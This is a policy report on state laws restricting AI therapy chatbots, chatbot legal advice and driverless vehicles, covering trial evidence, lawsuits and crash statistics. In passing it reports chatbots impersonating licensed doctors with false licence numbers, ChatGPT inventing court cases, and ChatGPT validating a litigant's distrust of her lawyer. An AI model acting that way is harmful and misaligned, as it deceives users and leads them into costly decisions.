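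In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude treated the least and most dangerous questions much as clinicians would. Responses to intermediate-risk questions, which may be the ones a worried person is most likely to ask, were inconsistent.

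OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports progress since then. An updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The 91% isn't comparable with the therapists' 93%, because OpenAI used different conversations and a different definition of a good response.

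OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Even a low rate of bad responses would affect many of them.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no court decided what had caused her son's death.

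These cases don't show how many deaths chatbots have caused. A person who is already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, and some people may have stayed alive because they confided in one. But the allegations are serious, and they fit what the tests found.

Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI sold its chatbot as therapy. But Garcia alleged that Character.AI had presented its product as a licensed psychotherapist, and the Illinois act might well cover that. The act would do less about a teenager who starts by asking ChatGPT for help with homework and ends up discussing suicide with it.

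### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

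| Symptoms | Average change after four weeks, Therabot | Average change after four weeks, waiting list | Published effect size (four and eight weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

An effect size gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. A simpler calculation for depression, dividing the 3.5-point difference between the groups by the standard deviation of individual changes (about 6.1 points), gives a lower figure of roughly 0.6. That would still be a worthwhile improvement for many people.

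People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can make any treatment look better by comparison. With a waiting list as the control, the trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or how much of the benefit came from having something to do every day. It also excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, the groups for whom a bad response would be most dangerous.

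The researchers also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times because they were concerned about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. The results are therefore for a chatbot monitored by people, and a company that sells one may not want to pay for the monitoring. With only 106 users, the trial was also likely to miss rare harms. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

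Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, a trial with 104 women in Ukraine who had anxiety disorders. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% among those who saw a therapist three times a week, and by 30% to 35% among those who used the chatbot. But few health systems could offer everyone three sessions a week, especially during a war.

### How well the ban fits the hazard

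A company with a well-tested therapy chatbot has no legal way to offer it in Illinois as therapy. The act would forbid the Dartmouth researchers from providing Therabot there, even with clinicians reading the conversations as they did in the trial. Even another trial might be illegal, because it is unclear whether recruiting volunteers counts as offering therapy "to the public". Utah's sandbox at least produces data on whether the software works, but the Illinois act may prevent anyone in the state from collecting such data.

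The first effects were roughly what Wright's criticism would predict. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, had stopped offering it in Illinois. The company told users that the state had banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots it meant to regulate free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but people in Illinois can still use ChatGPT. Another company, Earkick, changed its product's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", which does not itself improve the chatbot's responses.

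Therapists are in short supply. *Mental health professionals* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's analysis of a similar bill, reports that 60% of psychologists can't take new patients. Hillman called the idea that AI could fill the shortage "a dangerous myth", but for someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to AI is often no treatment. It is therefore fairer to compare AI with the waiting list in the Therabot trial than with a good therapist.

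There is still a good reason to restrict the use of the word "therapy". People who think they are in treatment may stop looking for help, and may assume that what they say is confidential. A rule against selling an untested chatbot as therapy would address both problems. Illinois could also have given developers a way to prove that a product works, perhaps through the FDA or supervised trials. Wright told Marketplace that she could see a future for mental health chatbots that experts help to design, researchers test rigorously and people monitor. The Illinois act leaves little room for such chatbots, even though they would still involve work for psychologists.

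### Which states followed

Nevada's law took effect a month before the Illinois act. It forbids companies to present an AI system as a therapist or to offer one "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. The maximum fine is $15,000. A general chatbot could fall outside this rule too, since nobody programmed it specifically for therapy.

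Rhode Island copied most of the Illinois act in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. Tennessee forbids only advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah, which permits the chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine, so the total depends on what counts as a ban. New York legislators have proposed a bill that would cover many licensed professions.

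California came close to joining them. Senator Steve Padilla modelled a bill, SB 903, on the Illinois act. He said in his office's *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that algorithms are "not fit to take over the job of human therapists". Associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists co-sponsored the bill. Its supporters included a union of healthcare workers and the California Board of Psychology, which licenses psychologists.

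Teladoc, which sells online healthcare, and the state's Chamber of Commerce were among the opponents. Teladoc argued that therapists should be free to choose their own tools. The Medical Board of California asked for any studies of how the Illinois act had affected people there, and wondered whether enough time had passed to tell. The committee's analysis doesn't cite any studies of those effects.

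LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. As in Illinois, hardly any legislators voted against the therapists' position, but in California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

### Rules for what chatbots do

California already regulated chatbots' behaviour by law. Padilla's earlier bill, SB 243, requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a person. The companies must also report instances of suicidal thoughts to the state every year, and injured people can sue.

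This fits the known deaths better than the Illinois act does, because a company can't avoid the duty by removing the word "therapy" from its website. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Under the law, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

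Utah has regulated mental health chatbots in a similar way since May 2025. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence if the state later accuses it of a violation.

These laws also have weaknesses. A chatbot could give every user the number of a crisis line and still be harmful in the rest of the conversation, and a person who is deeply attached to a chatbot may already know that it isn't human. Nobody seems to have shown yet that such laws prevent suicides.

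They can also conflict with a therapy ban. As Teladoc pointed out, a chatbot has to detect suicidal thoughts before it can follow a crisis protocol, but SB 903 would have forbidden AI in psychotherapy from detecting mental states. The Illinois act forbids licensed therapists from using AI to detect them, so a rule meant to protect vulnerable clients could deprive them of a useful warning.

It is unclear whether Illinois has fined anyone under its act. Pennsylvania, which is on neither list of states with AI therapy laws, sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that claimed to hold medical licences. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that journalists then tried other companion and role-playing sites. Chatbots on five of them claimed to be licensed doctors, and each gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

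## Lawyers, chatbots and the ban on unlicensed advice

The Illinois act restricts AI in one field, while New York's Senate Bill 7263 originally covered fourteen. It would have made companies liable when a chatbot gave advice that only a licence holder may give. Law was one of the fourteen fields, and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether software can break their monopoly. The bill's sponsors have since narrowed it to chatbots that pose as professionals, and it has not passed.

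### Who may give legal advice

Practising law without a licence is illegal in every American state and usually a misdemeanour in New York. Attorneys general and local prosecutors bring some cases, bar associations bring others, and in Texas the state's Supreme Court appoints a committee that can sue. Courts often make the final decision on what counts as practising law. Since judges are nearly always lawyers, the profession has more say over the limits of its own monopoly than optometrists or doctors have over theirs.

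Definitions of practising law are vague. New York's covers appearing as an attorney, giving legal advice, providing legal services and claiming to be entitled to practise, according to a summary by the lawyer Oliver Roberts in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The American Bar Association tried to write a model definition in 2002 but gave up after the Justice Department and the FTC objected that the draft would shut out useful competitors.

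A common rule of thumb is that anyone may explain the law in general, but only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. For example, a neighbour can give tenants a leaflet saying that landlords must make repairs, but a neighbour who reads a tenant's lease, tells her to withhold March's rent and drafts the letter may be practising law.

A chatbot can move from general legal information to unlicensed advice in the middle of a conversation. A user might ask how eviction works, then add that the notice came on Tuesday and that the heating has been broken since November. Tailoring the answer to those facts makes it more useful, but also more likely to count as unlicensed advice.

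Giving legal advice without a licence is an offence even if the advice is good and nobody pays for it. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a simple court form when a debt collector sues them. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from prosecuting the volunteers, on free speech grounds. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a more lenient test to the state's law.

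### The Texas software case

Quicken Family Lawyer, a 1990s program, asked users questions and filled in wills, leases and other common documents. The Texas committee, most of whose members were lawyers, sued its publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was unauthorised practice of law and banned its sale in the state.

Parsons argued that selling the program was publishing, like selling a book of forms. This was a weak defence in Texas, where courts had already stopped people from selling will kits. The judge also thought the program did more than a book could, because it chose a suitable document and adapted the wording to the user's answers. A modern chatbot can do both, so by the judge's reasoning it is plainly practising law.

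The ban lasted about five months. The legislature changed the definition of practising law to exclude books, forms, computer software and similar products, provided they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. In June the appeals court threw out the ruling because the law it relied on had changed.

The newcomer fared much better here than Opternative did in South Carolina, where the legislature itself wrote the ban. Many households already used Parsons's product, and legislators could see what voters would lose. Texas also chose a lighter remedy for the danger that buyers might trust the program too much by requiring the publisher to warn them. It is less clear whether a chatbot that discusses a user's case for an hour is a "similar product".

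### What New York's bill would have banned

Assembly member John Zaccaro introduced the first version in March 2025. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), covered professions regulated by the state's Education Law and any medical or psychological advice, but had no clause on lawyers. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's version, introduced a month later, added lawyers. The other thirteen professions, according to The Blaze, were doctors, dentists, nurses, pharmacists, optometrists, podiatrists, physical therapists, veterinarians, engineers, architects, psychologists, social workers and mental health counsellors.

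Under the Senate bill, a company could not let its chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill didn't define "substantive". In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a guide for companies, the law firm Perkins Coie expected courts to have great difficulty separating general information from professional guidance.

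The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, warned that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result or summarising a clause in a lease. That may be an exaggeration, because the ban applied only to answers that would be illegal coming from a person, and librarians are not prosecuted for explaining what a drug does. But a company that could be sued would have to guess where a court would draw the line, and its safest option would be to make the chatbot refuse.

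Anyone could have sued for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful. The association complained that plaintiffs would not have to show harm, but that seems inconsistent with limiting them to actual damages. The threat of a suit would still have cost companies money, even where the plaintiff was likely to lose.

Companies would have had to tell users, in type as large as any on the website, that they were talking to AI, but this would not have protected the companies from liability. A chatbot could have broken the law by giving a sensible answer about a lease, even if it had clearly said it was not a lawyer. In Texas, that same warning makes legal software lawful.

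The bill also excluded developers that only license their technology to others. OpenAI would still have been liable for ChatGPT's answers because it runs ChatGPT itself, so Roberts was only partly right to take this as an exemption for the makers of leading models such as ChatGPT. If a housing charity had built a chatbot on the same model, the charity would have faced the lawsuit instead of OpenAI, despite having much less control over the model's output. Salop and Scheffman's theory about raising rivals' costs would predict some benefit for large AI companies as well as for lawyers, since small deployers are the least able to pay for a defence.

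### Who asked for it

No professional body is known to have asked for the bill. The published memoranda show who supported or opposed it after it was introduced, which is weaker evidence than the Illinois social workers' statement that they initiated the bill in their state.

The closest thing to a request from lawyers is the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The association's committee on AI wrote it in January, nine months after Gonzalez introduced the bill. The committee's opinions do not represent the association unless its governing bodies adopt them. The committee supported the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. It asked legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health.

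The committee suggested an approach that might leave most legal work until later, which it probably would not have done if it wanted only to protect lawyers' fees. It did propose broadening the definition of "chatbot" to include systems that communicate through images or gestures.

Psychologists had an indirect influence. The American Psychological Association warned the FTC that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. The sponsors' memorandum quotes a New York Times report on this warning, reprinted in The Star as *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). But the association was addressing federal regulators about therapy, and its warning is a poor reason to restrict what software says about leases or bridges.

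Gonzalez gave other reasons for the bill in a statement of 6 March, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026). She pointed to chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers, and said people could still ask for general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. The bill's text contained no such condition. Roberts, a lawyer who also runs a company called Wickard.ai, thought the bill could be a "windfall for lawyers". He was speaking partly against his profession's interest, although he also has an interest in AI through his business.

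### The narrower version

The committee on Internet and technology had approved the bill by six votes to none in February, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. In May the sponsors rewrote it. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), differs from the old one in most of the ways that matter:

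| | Original bill | After May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot may not do | Give substantive information or advice that would be unlicensed practice | Impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlicensed practice |
| Company's state of mind | Not specified | Must knowingly permit it |
| Who can sue | Anyone, for damages | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | Actual damages, plus legal fees if wilful | $15,000 a day |
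| Does telling users it is AI protect the company? | No | No |
| Developers that only license a model | Excluded | Excluded |

The disclaimer rule makes much more sense in the new version. A banner saying "this is AI" should not excuse a chatbot that then claims to be a cardiologist and gives a licence number. The new text also protects a company when a user deliberately gets around its safeguards to make a chatbot impersonate someone.

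The change suited business. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* had asked legislators to limit the bill to impersonation, and the technology association had attacked the right to sue. Stigler would have expected a threatened profession to do badly against such well-organised opponents. But Gonzalez had already described the bill as a ban on impersonation in a March statement, so limiting it to impersonation may only have corrected the drafting. Dropping the right to sue looks more like a concession, because she had said in the same statement that users should be able to seek damages.

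LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly's version reached the floor calendar. The session ended that month with the bill still in committee. If legislators don't return to it before the end of the year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New York did pass a different chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots when the user is under 18, so legislators agreed on a rule about how chatbots behave with minors before they agreed on one about professional licences. Virginia's legislators shelved a bill much like the original S7263, according to the law firm Dechert, and a New Hampshire proposal covered every licensed profession but gave individuals no right to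 sue.

### Fabricated cases and a robot lawyer

The best-documented harm from legal chatbots is that they invent court decisions. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on six cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings about such made-up cases. It held more than 500 rulings by November 2025 and has kept growing.

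Many of those filings came from people representing themselves, but a large share came from lawyers, so a law licence doesn't stop someone from filing a fabricated citation. It does give the court more power over that person, because a lawyer can lose the right to practise. Judges can still fine people who represent themselves or throw out their claims. Fabricated citations are also easy to check, because an opponent can look for the case and find that it doesn't exist.

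The known fabrications are probably a small part of what people file with AI's help. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Detection software makes mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower. A filing with real citations can also make a hopeless argument, and nobody keeps a database of such filings.

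DoNotPay harmed its customers in a different way. The company advertised a "robot lawyer" that could write demand letters and start cases in small claims court. The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. A January 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its product performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

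The FTC used the ordinary law against deceptive advertising, so it did not need to decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. Its order lets the company keep selling letters, and repeat its advertising claim if it can prove the claim is true. Under rules against unauthorised practice, a company would still need a licence even if it proved that its software was better than most lawyers.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit

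Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has asked a federal court to apply the ban on unlicensed legal advice to ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. About a year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the chatbot "validated her distrust". She dismissed the lawyer and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose.

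Nippon Life won both of the cases that a woman brought against it with ChatGPT's help, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). In March 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million, most of it in punitive damages. The complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the court process. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending in October.

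Two Illinois laws might apply to chatbots that give legal advice. One, from the nineteenth century, forbids unlicensed people to practise law, and the other, from 1917, forbids corporations to provide legal services to customers. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious choice, but Nippon relied on the older one. If a court ever applies the 1917 law to chatbots, testing will not help an AI company, because the ban would apply to the company simply for being a corporation.

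The lawyer gave better advice than ChatGPT here, telling the client the right answer even though the client did not want to hear it. He had a reason to refuse, because he could have got into trouble for filing baseless motions, while ChatGPT faced no such risk. This accountability is an advantage of licensing people, and it might justify requiring legal chatbots to warn users about signed releases and court penalties.

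But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. People wrote hopeless motions by hand long before ChatGPT, and an AI company hears only the user's side. The plaintiff, Nippon, is also Dela Torre's opponent and wants its costs back, which is a separate matter from whether Dela Torre deserved better advice. Insurers gain from any rule that makes it harder for claimants to sue without a lawyer, so the insurance industry has its own interest in the result.

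### Compared with a lawyer, and with nobody

Early tests gave good reason for caution. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they gave false or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The companies had advertised these products as largely free of invented citations. Many of the questions were deliberately hard, however, and nobody gave them to lawyers for comparison.

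In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put about 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers who worked without AI. ChatGPT's answers were accurate about 80% of the time and the lawyers' about 71%. The specialist products were better than ChatGPT at citing proper sources. Vendors could choose whether to take part, which may have made the specialist products look better, but this doesn't explain ChatGPT's score. Models have improved a great deal since then.

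But a client needs more than correct answers to research questions. Someone facing eviction may not know that the date on the envelope matters, and a good lawyer will ask about it. The tests supplied the relevant facts, so they didn't measure this skill. A chatbot can ask questions too, and researchers could measure whether it asks the right ones by having actors play clients who reveal some facts only when asked, much as medical schools test students with actors playing patients.

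People may also trust the answers too readily. In experiments with 288 people, researchers at British universities found that participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. The participants had no good way to tell whether ChatGPT's advice was better.

Most poor Americans who might turn to a chatbot for legal advice would otherwise have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income people get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that more than 70% of debt-collection suits in the places it studied ended in default judgments, usually because the person being sued never responded. A chatbot that is right in four out of five debt cases could help many of these people, because those who don't respond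 nearly always lose.

That reasoning fails when acting on bad advice is worse than doing nothing. An immigrant who files a hopeless application may alert the authorities and end up facing deportation. A defendant who confesses on bad advice can't take it back. The original New York bill treated these cases the same as a small debt, and would have taken the chatbot away from all of these people without giving any of them a lawyer.

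### Utah's sandbox for legal services

Utah has tested whether legal help is safe when lawyers do not control it. Its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in August 2020, more than five years before the state's trials of AI prescribing. Businesses could apply to offer legal services under non-lawyer owners, through trained helpers without a law licence, or through software. Some helpers advised people on medical debt, and others helped victims of domestic violence seek protective orders.

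The court set up an office to look for three kinds of harm:

- a customer gets a wrong or unsuitable legal result
- a customer fails to use a legal right, through ignorance or bad advice
- a customer buys a service that is unnecessary or unsuitable

Providers had to send the office data on their services and on complaints, and those with riskier models had to report more often. The office reported roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services. A 2022 Stanford study, *Legal Innovation After Reform*, also found no sign of substantial harm to consumers. Lucy Ricca, who co-wrote the study, had been the first director of Utah's office, so she was partly judging her own work, although the complaint data were public.

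The low complaint rate is encouraging, but many harmed customers may never complain. A tenant who never learns that she had a good defence won't complain about the adviser who overlooked it. If only one harmed customer in fifty complains, one complaint per 3,000 services would mean that one customer in 60 was harmed. Nobody knows the real ratio, and lawyers' clients miss mistakes in the same way. Bar associations count complaints per lawyer, not per service, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

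The sandbox also tests some licensing rules better than others. The Stanford study found that lawyers were still central to most of the businesses, so the results are mainly evidence against the rule that only lawyers may own a law firm. They give some support to letting trained people handle narrow problems. They provide much less evidence about software that advises the public on any legal question without a lawyer, because few of the services worked that way.

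Utah's record weakens the claim that people need a licensed lawyer for every piece of legal help, though it does not prove that a general chatbot is safe. The harms in the other cases can be addressed without requiring a licensed lawyer. Courts can punish whoever cites an invented case in a filing, and the FTC can stop a company from advertising a robot lawyer it has never tested. Nippon's complaint is the hardest to address with such remedies, because the sanctions there fall on the user and leave the chatbot's maker with little reason to change it.

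A state that wanted better evidence could ask independent lawyers to grade a random sample of a legal chatbot's conversations and a matching sample of advice from ordinary law firms. The graders would catch missed defences that no customer complains about. They would also measure how often licensed lawyers miss defences, a figure that neither New York's legislators nor their critics had.

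## Drivers' unions and robotaxis

Drivers' unions have asked legislators to require a human on board, and they have stopped many bills that would have let cars and trucks operate without one. They turned to legislators because drivers, unlike lawyers or optometrists, have no monopoly to defend against driverless cars. Almost any adult can get a driving licence, and no board of drivers decides who may carry passengers.

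The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, with 1.3 million members, leads the campaign. Its main opponent is Waymo, which runs robotaxis (driverless taxis) and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, so there is far better evidence about them than about online eye tests or therapy chatbots. They crash much less often than human drivers do. But crash rates don't include the times a robotaxi has blocked a fire engine, and they are weak evidence about heavy trucks, which the Teamsters' California bills were about.

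### The California truck bills

In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have banned self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds unless a human driver was on board. According to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023), the head of the California Labor Federation called driverless trucks dangerous and estimated that removing the drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state.

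Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling it unnecessary. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already required safety drivers in these trucks, and FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reports that the bill would have made the requirement permanent. Without the bill, the DMV could drop the requirement once satisfied that the trucks were safe.

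The Teamsters tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, which they announced as a bill to protect "Middle Class Jobs, Motorist Safety". Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who introduced the bill, said the legislature had to decide when autonomous trucking was safe and when there was "a REAL plan for our trucking workers". Crash data could not show whether the second condition had been met. Newsom vetoed this bill too, complaining that its backers had not accepted his office's amendments.

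### Bills that never passed

Elsewhere the unions mostly needed to stop bills, which is easier than passing them. By May 2026 labour groups had blocked proposals that would have helped driverless car companies in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). A Teamsters spokesman said the union would "do everything in our power to block any dangerous AV bills" that did not provide for human operators and local control. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington among the states where the Teamsters helped defeat such bills. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City.

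In Illinois the Teamsters opposed a pilot programme for driverless cars and trucks. Their press release included a graphic that read "Driverless Doesn't Vote We Do". A local union president said companies were rushing the vehicles out without considering "the millions of workers they could displace" or the safety standards the public demands.

In the spring of 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office removed a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing from an economic development bill after meeting labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. The union represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays this from the Boston Globe, which quoted a transport consultant at Harvard calling unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

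Drivers have mostly won against Alphabet, even though it is very large and well organised and Stigler expected threatened occupations to do badly against a few companies of that kind. One reason may be that voters are on the drivers' side. In a Pew poll from February 2026, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

Boston and Minneapolis have considered requiring a person in every robotaxi. Boston councillors proposed to keep driverless cars off the streets until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' employment and set permit rules. Even then, each car would have needed a human safety operator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). In Minneapolis, four council members proposed that a licensed driver sit in each car as a "safety monitor", within reach of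 the controls and earning at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a "de facto ban", according to Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026). That is close to the truth, because a company that must pay a driver for every robotaxi loses its main advantage over a taxi company.

### The lawsuit over driverless trucks

In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that let heavy trucks operate without a driver. Manufacturers must first test the trucks with safety drivers, according to NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026). On 5 August the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed.

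The suit is largely about jobs. California agencies must study the economic effects of major regulations, and the union accuses the DMV of avoiding this by using a process meant for rules that cost or save less than $50 million in their first year. The union says the DMV claimed that no jobs would be lost. According to the complaint, more than 200,000 jobs will eventually be at risk, and Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* adds a similar number of self-employed drivers.

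Both sides could be partly right. If a driver earns $60,000 a year, losing 850 jobs would cost drivers about $50 million a year in wages, but 850 is less than 0.5% of the jobs the union is worried about. Job losses may be small in the first year because the trucks have to go through testing first.

R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit. The free-market institute objects that the union wants the rules repealed rather than the missing study done, and sees the talk of safety as a cover for protecting jobs. But the union was open about its concern for jobs. In the press release announcing the suit, Teamsters (2026) called the trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of members.

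The safety argument in that release extends the dangers of robotaxis to trucks. Peter Finn, who co-chairs Teamsters California, said those dangers "scale up exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier. A truck that weighs 16 times as much carries 16 times the energy at the same speed, and more at highway speeds, so a crash could be far worse. But the added energy doesn't show how often driverless trucks will crash. Neither does Waymo's good record, which comes from passenger cars, mostly on city streets.

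### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It excludes motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

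Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of these, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. They compared Waymo's rate with the rate of crashes by human drivers in police records.

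Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is more recent and covers more miles. It also starts from police records, but gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. It then raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
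| Fewer crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (60% to 75%) | not in the main results |
| Fewer crashes with any injury | 81% (68% to 89%) | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Fewer crashes in which an airbag opened | not studied | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | not studied | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |

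The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The intervals in the Waymo column are approximate, based on Waymo's published crash counts and treating the human rate as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were only about three such crashes. Waymo would expect 58 from human drivers.

The two studies agree closely on the percentages but not on how often people crash. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS counted Oakland and other surrounding areas while Waymo gave the most weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's method seems fairer to its cars, but it also leaves more choices to the company.

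In a deliberately harsh test, which compares Waymo's own count of its injury crashes (0.67) with the lower IIHS rate for human drivers (1.49), Waymo's figure is still 55% lower. Its advantage is therefore very unlikely to result from its choice of baseline.

Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's robotaxis are safer than human drivers. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the general driving population. The differences were nearly as large when Waymo was compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features.

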